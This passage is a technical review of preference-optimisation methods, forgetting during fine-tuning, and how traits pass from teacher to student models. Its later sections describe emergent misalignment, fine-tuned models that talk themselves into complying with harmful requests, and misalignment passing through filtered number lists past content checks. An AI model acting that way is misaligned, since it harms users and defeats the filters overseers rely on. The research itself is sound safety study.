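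In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on summaries, with three seeds per method. With $\beta$ at 0.01, DPO peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then declined, even with an added SFT term. On Anthropic's conversations, with $\beta$ at 0.05, the SFT term lowered the win rate from 71.1 to 66.5 per cent. The term helps keep the chosen responses probable but does not limit how the policy changes elsewhere, so a remedy for displacement may not prevent over-optimisation.

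Nguyen and colleagues instead weight each pair by how likely its responses still are:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The method also caps the weight so that a few pairs don't dominate. For the policy that raised the chosen response by 2 and lowered the rejected one by 1, the weight is $e^{2-1} = 2.72$. For the policy that lowered the chosen response by 1 and the rejected one by 4, it is $e^{-5} = 0.007$, so the pair has almost no further effect. On the conversations, this method reached a win rate of 74.0 per cent. It works partly as automatic early stopping, because more and more pairs lose their influence as the policy drifts.

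### Why DPO keeps pushing on pairs it has already learned

DPO's weight on a pair, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. In a simple model where nothing else changes, the margin $m$ grows at the rate $\sigma(-m)$. Starting from zero, it satisfies $m + e^m = t + 1$ after a training time $t$:

| Training time | Margin | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
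| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 |

Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the margin. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 6.9 means that the ratio between the two probabilities has changed by a factor of about $10^{30}$. The chosen response can contribute at most 0.8 to the margin, because its log-probability starts at −8 and cannot exceed 0. The rest has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

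Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse many pairs together, approximating the network as linear around its starting point. If some update can order every pair correctly, training approaches the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, and a few difficult pairs determine that direction. In their GPT-2 experiments with 1,000 pairs, the 10 per cent of pairs with the most accumulated weight held about 11 per cent of the total at first and 40 to 44 per cent after 1,000 passes. The weights also became concentrated within three passes on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is closer to normal practice because developers rarely make more than a few passes. If the difficult pairs are mislabelled, further training mostly reinforces the errors.

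Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame an imbalance between the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. The derivative of DPO's loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen response has a log-probability of −6 and the rejected one −10, the loss is about 55 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability. They propose Balanced-DPO, which reweights the gradient to remove the imbalance.

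The imbalance depends partly on the choice of units, since the two derivatives are equal in size when taken with respect to log-probabilities. The theory also assumes that changing one response's score hardly affects another's, whereas similarity between responses is central to Razin and colleagues' account. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, the difference between DPO and PPO-like updates mostly disappeared when the training data matched the policy's own distribution, which fits the earlier evidence in favour of new samples.

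### Settings and seeds, method by method

In Li's comparison on school mathematics, repeated runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model had standard deviations of 0.2 points for IPO, 0.6 for SFT and DPO, and 1.8 for KTO and SimPO. These are rough estimates from three seeds per method.

Settings usually matter more than the choice of method. *ξ-DPO* separates pairs by the gap in reward between their responses and reports win rates for different settings. Its DPO figures come from an earlier paper on β-DPO.

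| Gap between responses | DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | DPO, $\beta$ = 0.5 | SimPO, $\gamma$ = 6 | SimPO, $\gamma$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 43.0 | 33.0 | 3.2 | 49.5 |
| Large | 7.0 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 30.2 |

**DPO.** The usual $\beta$ of 0.1 was better for small gaps and much worse for large ones. A larger value can also help when labels are noisy. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers to build the preference pairs. After training with $\beta$ at 0.1, it solved 5.1 per cent of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration, with $\beta$ at 5, solved 13.6 per cent, which was still worse than SFT.

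The choice of $\beta$ and learning rate may matter little when the labels are clear. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to detect paraphrases, using the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect one as the rejected response. Changing either setting made only a modest difference.

Some methods adjust $\beta$ during training. Liao and colleagues describe β-DPO, which sets $\beta$ according to the quality of the preference pairs, and ε-DPO, which adjusts it for each pair by testing nearby values. Each method adds its own setting.

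**SimPO.** The table cannot establish that SimPO's margin $\gamma$ matters only for small gaps, as it seems to show, because the two rows also use different values of $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 2, as in the first row, a $\gamma$ of 6 sets a target at which the chosen response's typical token is 20 times as likely as the rejected one's. With $\beta$ at 10, as in the second, the same $\gamma$ sets a target of only 1.8 times. The difference between the rows could therefore come from the data, the ratio $\gamma/\beta$, or both. The learning rate also matters. *GAW-PO* (2026) doubled the rate from SimPO's official code, $10^{-6}$, because SimPO learned nothing at that rate.

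SimPO also has no reference model to keep the policy close to the starting model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives SimPO's core from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely instead of staying near a reference model. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy. This is DPO's optimum without the reference probability, so a fluent answer and a string of nonsense with the same reward would be equally likely, however rarely the starting model wrote nonsense. SimPO's length normalisation and margin are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation.

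Çağatan and Akgün then ran this form of reinforcement learning online, with Pythia models and a separate reward model. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, models of all three sizes over-optimised, whereas training with a KL penalty stayed stable. Lowering the rate to $10^{-7}$ stabilised the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat SFT even at half that rate. The smallest model did about as well without the entropy reward, so that reward was not what kept the good runs stable. These were single runs, but they suggest that SimPO is stable because of its fixed dataset, its margin and a low learning rate. Their DPO runs on Anthropic's conversations also proved unreliable, with results that varied widely between runs and did not beat SFT.

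**ORPO.** ORPO has no reference model either, but its SFT term raises the probability of the chosen response. On the worked pair, with the usual $\lambda$ of 0.1, the upward push on the chosen response is about ten times the downward push on the rejected one, which makes displacement unlikely. At $\lambda = 1$, the upward push is less than twice as strong as the downward one. With a small $\lambda$, however, the model may learn little beyond SFT. Consistent with this, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO did much better when it was run after SFT and without its own SFT term.

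KTO estimates its reference point from a single batch, so the estimate is noisy. If the log-probability changes it averages have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 2.5 for a batch of 4 and about 0.6 for a batch of 64. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an error of 2.5 shifts the sigmoid's input by 0.25. This changes the weight of an example near the reference point by less than 2 per cent, but the weight of an example at a scaled distance of 2 by about 20 per cent. The noise should therefore matter most when batches are small and the policy has already moved far from the reference model.

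The learning rate may be the greater risk. *GAW-PO* trained KTO at half DPO's learning rate because higher rates degrade training at this $\beta$, although Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 2 to 10 times DPO's rate.

**PPO.** In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list PPO's main difficulties as errors in the reward model, the computation that sampling requires, and sensitivity to noisy rewards and to the value model's starting point. Newer algorithms without a value model can still fail. Li trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with three variants of GRPO. The model scored 31.2 per cent before training. After training, it scored 58.0 per cent with one variant, the best result in the comparison, and 39.6 and 5.2 per cent with the other two.

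### Adding PPO's clipping to DPO and KTO

Unlike PPO, DPO and KTO do not limit how far each batch can move the policy. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed adding such a limit to both. Their version of DPO, P²O, saves a copy of the policy before each batch and takes several steps on that batch. It multiplies each implicit reward by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability under the saved copy. It computes the margin with and without clipping these ratios to between 0.85 and 1.15, and uses the smaller result. A KL penalty limits the total drift.

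In the worked pair, the implicit rewards are 0.2 for the chosen response and −0.1 for the rejected one. Suppose that since the last copy, the chosen response has become 1.3 times as likely and the rejected one 0.8 times as likely. The unclipped margin is 1.3 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.340, and the clipped margin is 1.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.315, so the loss uses 0.315. PKTO, the KTO version, measures the rewards relative to a moving average over the batch.

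In PPO, clipping stops the loss from pushing the policy further once the ratio reaches its limit, because the advantage is a fixed number. P²O's loss, as written, keeps pushing after that point because its implicit reward depends on the policy.

The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2 model on Anthropic's data. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly, and drift is the average KL divergence per token.

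| Method | Accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.560 | 1.125 |
| IPO | 0.487 | 0.865 |
| KTO | 0.527 | 2.764 |
| P²O | 0.547 | 0.871 |
| PKTO | 0.593 | 0.409 |

PKTO drifted least, but the evidence is weak. The models had at most a billion parameters, and each dataset supplied 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs, so the accuracies have a margin of error of about ten points. Nobody judged the models' answers. The KTO baseline took its reference point from the average change on the batch's chosen responses instead of from mismatched pairs, as KTO does, so its large drift may not reflect the original method. DPO was ahead of P²O on one of the three datasets with both larger models, although Liu and colleagues write that their two methods took the top two places in every test.

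The P²O ablations also weaken the case that DPO needs clipping. Without the clip, P²O's drift rose to 60.9, compared with 1.125 for ordinary DPO, so the clip mainly controls instability caused by P²O's added ratios and repeated steps. Even with the clip, training collapsed when the number of steps per batch rose from three to five.

### Failures, symptoms and remedies

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
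|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Repetitive or meaningless text, or a sudden jump in KL divergence | Lower the learning rate and take fewer steps per batch |
| Likelihood displacement | The chosen response becomes less likely and unwanted answers appear, although the loss improves | Remove pairs with similar responses, or add an SFT term |
| Over-optimisation in direct preference methods | Sampled answers get worse while the loss keeps falling | Stop earlier, raise $\beta$, try IPO or sample new pairs |
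| Exploiting a reward model in RLHF | The reward rises while people's ratings fall | Strengthen the KL penalty and collect new human labels |
| Badly matched settings | Results change greatly with $\beta$, $\gamma$ or the learning rate | Tune again for each model and dataset, and repeat the best runs |
| No reference model in SimPO | The policy drifts into unusual text | Use a low learning rate or add a KL penalty |
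| Weak penalty in ORPO | The model behaves much as it would after SFT alone | Raise $\lambda$, or run SFT first and drop ORPO's SFT term |
| Noisy reference point in KTO | Results vary with the batch size | Use larger batches |

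## What a model forgets when it is fine-tuned

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model trained on chemistry questions may get worse at programming or stop refusing dangerous requests, although its training data contained neither. Some researchers blame supervised fine-tuning itself, because models trained by reinforcement learning forget less. Others think the loss function matters little, and that models forget when they are trained on text very different from what they would generate. Since 2026, researchers have also argued that much of the reported forgetting comes from poorly chosen settings.

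### Teaching a model a company's documents

The table gives the full results of the experiment from the SFT section, in which Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents. The last step restored most of what the model had lost.

| Training | Questions about the documents (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
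| The same mix, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

In the last step, the original Qwen3-8B, as the teacher, graded the new model's answers to general chat prompts. This training used no company documents, yet the knowledge score rose by five points, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better also answers questions better. Using a LoRA adapter was less effective, since the model learned less from the documents and still lost instruction-following ability.

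Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions after SFT on its own answers (see the section on SFT). This happened at every practical learning rate, although the model had nothing to learn from the answers. Sampling noise may be the reason. Suppose the model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a sample contains the third token, SFT raises that token's score by 0.910, and if it contains another token, SFT lowers the score by 0.090. These changes average zero, but a finite batch always contains slightly too many of some tokens, so the first update shifts the model and leaves the data slightly off-policy. Later batches should on average pull the model back, so the damage depends on the size of the steps.

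Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They used text the model had written itself to preserve its old behaviour, and compared the ordinary SFT loss on the sampled tokens with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary. The KL penalty preserved the old behaviour better. As with soft targets in distillation, it has the same average gradient as the SFT loss but less noise.

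### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

The best-known case against SFT concerns new versions of a task the model has just learned. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24, and a navigation task set in real streets. In training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, and the model gave directions by compass point. In the test, the three cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the model gave directions as "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rules.

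Chu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, using equal computation. The table gives success rates under the changed rules. For navigation, the success rate is the share of single steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
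| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The collapse after SFT is more striking than the gain from reinforcement learning, which is only about three points on the card task. Reinforcement learning also needed a first round of SFT, because without it the base model's answers were too disorganised to score and every run failed. But when reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, it could not restore performance under the changed rules.

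Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They then told the Sokoban models to answer with numbers, but counted only answers that used the original words, such as "up" and "down". The models scored almost as well as on the training task, so they could still solve the puzzles but ignored the change to an instruction that had never varied in training.

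The remedy was to replace the names of the four moves with random words in each new training example and explain what the words meant. Models trained this way followed unfamiliar instructions. When the examples also included worked reasoning, the models handled harder puzzles too, and matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning. But the worked reasoning came from a model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The result therefore shows that SFT can pass on a general solution, but not whether it could have found one itself.

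Training for too short a time can also make SFT look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, its instruction following was worse than before training. After eight passes it was better, provided the solutions were good:

| Solutions in the training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Instruction following |
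|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning by Qwen3-32B | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same answers without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

All three datasets contained the same mathematics problems, so the quality of the solutions determined whether training on them helped or harmed programming. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse even with the best data. These experiments started from base models, which had few assistant skills to lose, so they are better evidence about generalisation than about forgetting. For models that also process images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise attributes part of the generalisation gap between RL and SFT to the data, and proposes filtering the data to narrow it.

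### Distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured forgetting by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and testing it on six unrelated benchmarks. They ran dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between the new skill and the benchmark scores. As the new skill improved, the benchmark scores stayed almost level with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

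The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. To test this more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any digit of the correct parity as a right answer. KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in this network, and 71 per cent in the language models. No measure of how far the weights had moved explained more than 58 per cent.

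The digit task shows why SFT and reinforcement learning differ. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives a probability of 0.4 to the label 4, 0.1 to each of the other even digits and 0.2 to the odd digits together. The nearest perfect solution scales up the probabilities of the even digits until they sum to one, at a KL divergence from the original of log(1/0.8) = 0.22. If the training data labels every even digit 0, SFT has to move the network to a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under simplified conditions it ends at the nearest solution.

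When SFT used labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as small as possible, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is the strongest evidence that the SFT loss itself does not cause the forgetting. A further test on chemistry questions supports this conclusion. A method that sampled the model's own answers at each step and trained only on the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which also learns from wrong answers but used text from outside the model, caused about as much as SFT.

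But the model's own text goes out of date as training changes the model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with SFT on correct answers written by the starting model, using Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. For a similar gain on the new task, SFT caused much more forgetting than GRPO. Having the model write new answers at the start of every pass substantially reduced SFT's forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so new samples seem to protect a model more than the penalty does.

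This result is compatible with the background section's account of forward KL, the divergence that SFT minimises. Forward KL covers every option in the training data, but data for a new task contains none of the old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a simple model with one old and one new behaviour, that SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero. Mixing in old examples prevents this. The proof leaves out the prompt, which in a real model helps keep the two behaviours separate.

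Two more results fit the idea that distance matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own text is presumably more like the teacher's. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a small theoretical model that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because fitting their style shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers.

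Other findings suggest that KL divergence alone does not predict forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old skills than one trained by SFT, although its outputs had moved further in KL divergence. Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model training on mathematics kept learning to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve others from the same training set. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell.

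### How much better tuning explains

On-policy training normally needs a reward or a stronger teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which needs neither. Its teacher is a copy of the model that is given an expert's answer. On a tool-use task, this teacher's KL divergence from the original model was about half that of a model trained by SFT. Models trained by SDFT learned new tasks better and forgot less than those trained by SFT, but the training took about 2.5 times the computation.

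The gap was largest for a reasoning model trained on medical answers without reasoning. SFT lowered Olmo 3 7B Think's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and shortened its responses by 29 per cent, because the model copied the brief style of the examples. SDFT instead raised its accuracy to 43.7 per cent.

However, these experiments tuned each baseline only for its score on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) found that other settings reduced forgetting. On the tool-use task, an SFT run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower than the best run but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. The paper also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting after SFT. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain and caused essentially no forgetting.

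Joshi and colleagues then tuned SFT and SDFT on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, giving equal weight to the gain on the new task and the average loss over nine kinds of older ability. The results are in percentage points:

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

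The methods performed similarly on the first two tasks, but on the bar exam SDFT gained more and forgot less. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most three points on their validation data, SFT gained 7.3 points on the bar exam and SDFT gained 18.5. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Tuning therefore explains much of the reported gap, but on-policy training still has an advantage when a task is hard to learn without harming older skills.

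Low learning rates slow training. In experiments by Marek and colleagues, halving the rate roughly doubled the steps needed to reach the same loss. Their alternative to lowering the rate is replay, which mixes old material into the new training. They gave a small Llama chat model only the token that marks the start of a text, and it wrote passages resembling its pretraining data. A KL penalty on these passages almost eliminated forgetting while the model learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Training with the ordinary SFT loss on another model's pretraining data made forgetting worse, because the model then had to learn that data too.

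Replay works only if the model has spare capacity for the new material. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which used up nearly all its capacity. It could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty was.

### New facts and false answers

SFT on unfamiliar facts can also make a model more likely to give wrong answers about facts it already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of training questions whose answers the model did not know. The model learned these answers much more slowly than those that agreed with its existing knowledge, and its tendency to give false answers rose linearly as it learned the unfamiliar ones.

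This fits the warning by Gudibande and colleagues that a model trained to copy answers beyond its knowledge may learn to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises later work, which found that when a fine-tuned model cannot answer a question, its response imitates the answers to unfamiliar questions in the training data. That work also found that newly learned answers become more likely in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that learns that an obscure painter was born in Tromsø may start to name Tromsø as the birthplace of other people.

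Fine-tuning may still be able to teach facts despite these findings. For SDFT, Shenfeld and colleagues built a test from Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which their model had never seen. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required the model to use a fact that the question did not mention.

| Method | Direct questions, all details right (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
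|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

SDFT taught the facts in a more usable form than SFT, but the test did not measure whether the model gave more false answers about other subjects. If a developer can look up the right document, putting it in the prompt remains safer because it leaves the model unchanged.

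### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Refusing dangerous requests is a learned behaviour, and a model can lose it like any other. Ren and colleagues found that training on long reasoning made all three models they tested substantially more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the data contained only mathematics. Training on the same answers without the reasoning increased compliance much less.

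The models' reasoning suggests why they became less safe. They often began with a warning, then gave a justification for helping, for example that the request was educational. This pattern appeared in 6.3 per cent of responses before training, 31.0 per cent after training without the reasoning and 67.3 per cent after training with it. Ren and colleagues suspect that long solutions teach the model to persist when it meets an obstacle, and that it comes to treat its own refusal as an obstacle. If so, the loss of safety is partly due to generalisation, and better mathematics data would not prevent it.

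A developer who tests only the new skill will miss what the model has forgotten. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the forgetting appeared in tasks that require a written answer, including both of their safety tests, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. They also found that three tests of existing abilities, one each for general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led them to choose the same settings as all nine tests did.

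### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects far from its training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect, called emergent misalignment, from weakened refusals, because the model behaves badly even in response to ordinary requests rather than only complying with bad ones. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 after training models to write code with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

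In a control experiment, the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model therefore seems to learn from the apparent intent behind an example as well as from its content. This result is hard to explain by ordinary forgetting or by the unfamiliarity of the code alone.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also make a model misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Adding a direction associated with honesty to the model's internal activations reduced the rate only to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent.

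The work on personas offers one explanation, finding that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data act on the same small set of internal directions. These directions exist before fine-tuning and seem to represent a kind of character. Blocking them throughout training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on the harmful data raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Together, these results are good evidence that the directions help cause the misaligned answers.

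Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also find that the effect depends on the model's state before the narrow training. The model's internal activations on a test question, recorded before that training, partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well with clearly better behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as still contested, partly because studies use different models and data. Its benchmark pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same kind, which helps separate emergent misalignment from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

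### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment on forgetting would vary the source of the text and the loss separately. Copies of one model would learn the same task from four kinds of text: an outside expert's answers, outside answers reworded so that the model assigns them high probability, the model's own answers written before training, and its own answers regenerated at every step. Each kind of text would be used for SFT, and the regenerated answers would also be used for reinforcement learning. Every combination would get the same tuning budget, and forgetting would be compared between runs with equal gains on the new task.

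If forgetting depends on how far the training text is from the model's own, SFT on renewed or reworded answers should forget as little as reinforcement learning. If SFT itself causes the forgetting, reinforcement learning should still forget less when both methods use the same renewed answers. If the problem is mostly hyperparameter tuning, SFT on the expert's original answers should do about as well as the rest.

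The tasks should include some as hard as the bar exam, because the methods no longer produce clearly different results on easy ones. The experiment also needs several model families and sizes well above 14 billion parameters, since most of this evidence comes from models no larger than that. To test older skills, it should use both multiple-choice and open-ended questions about the same knowledge, to distinguish what the model has lost from what it still knows but no longer expresses.

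## What a student takes over from its teacher besides skill

Training on insecure code or risky financial advice can make a model misaligned, but a careful reader could find the fault in the training data. Other traits pass from teacher to student through text that shows little or no trace of them. Filtering the teacher's text for unwanted content, the usual way to protect a student, does not stop these traits.

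### A favourite animal learned from lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their experiment, which Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeat in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, runs as follows:

1. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711.
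3. A program discards every completion that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
4. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the rest by SFT, without the system prompt.
5. The experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

A student trained on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving teacher often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal. Feng, Springer and colleagues used a cat-loving teacher and 25,800 lists, and found that a student trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for one trained by full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues showed that number lists from a misaligned teacher can also pass on its misalignment.

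### Why unrelated text can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, which assumes that the teacher and student started from the same weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as follows: one small enough step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about.

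A linear approximation shows the reason. Suppose the trait changed the teacher's weights by $\delta$, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the model's scores on the number lists with respect to its weights. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

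$$\langle \delta,\; \eta J^{\top}J\delta\rangle = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

In a toy model with two weights, the preference for owls equals the first weight, and the score for some number equals the second weight plus half the first. The trait raises the teacher's first weight by 1, which raises its number score by 0.5. If the student takes a step of size 1 to match that score, its first weight rises by 0.25 and its second by 0.5. Its preference for owls therefore increases, although it trained only on numbers. If the student had a different initialisation, its number score might instead equal the second weight minus half the first. The same step would then lower its first weight, and so its preference for owls, by 0.25.

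The theorem covers a single step and gives no minimum size for the effect. Moving towards the teacher's weights also doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear in the student's behaviour.

In the preliminary note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher. They trained models on uniformly random numbers, estimated how much each number pushed the model towards a chosen animal, and left some numbers out of the loss. This changed which animal the models named as their favourite. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models built the same way but with different random seeds. The link between numbers and animals therefore seems to lie in the student's own weights, which would explain why a teacher with similar weights transmits a trait so well.

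### When the trait passes

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning is fragile. In their tests, it peaked at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt but in 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default prompt.

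Feng, Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to the learning rate, because lower ranks need higher rates. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait but needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter. Repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect as adding new ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo also obtained the effect with full fine-tuning in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), so it is not an artefact of LoRA.

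They then tested whether the teacher and student have to share an initialisation for the preference to transfer. They counted a student as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any of the control students did, whose teacher had no special preference. The first four rows show Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

| Teacher and student | Affected students (%) | Median rise among them (points) |
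|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different initialisation and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared initialisation, but it is usually much weaker without one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained for so long that its general language ability had declined. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the student moves towards the teacher when they share an initialisation but doesn't cover other cases.

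On-policy distillation also passes on preferences, even though the student writes all the text. Tang, Anand and Paulo filtered mentions of bears and related words out of the student's text, then had a teacher model that favoured bears grade what remained. The student picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The teacher's probabilities at each position still included animal names, and removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the effect.

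### Finding and removing a trait

Checking the meaning of the training text is not enough to stop a student from picking up its teacher's bias. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a biased teacher's paraphrases that had passed strict checks for faithfulness to the original. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when each student taught the next, a trait that had reached the first student faded only slowly.

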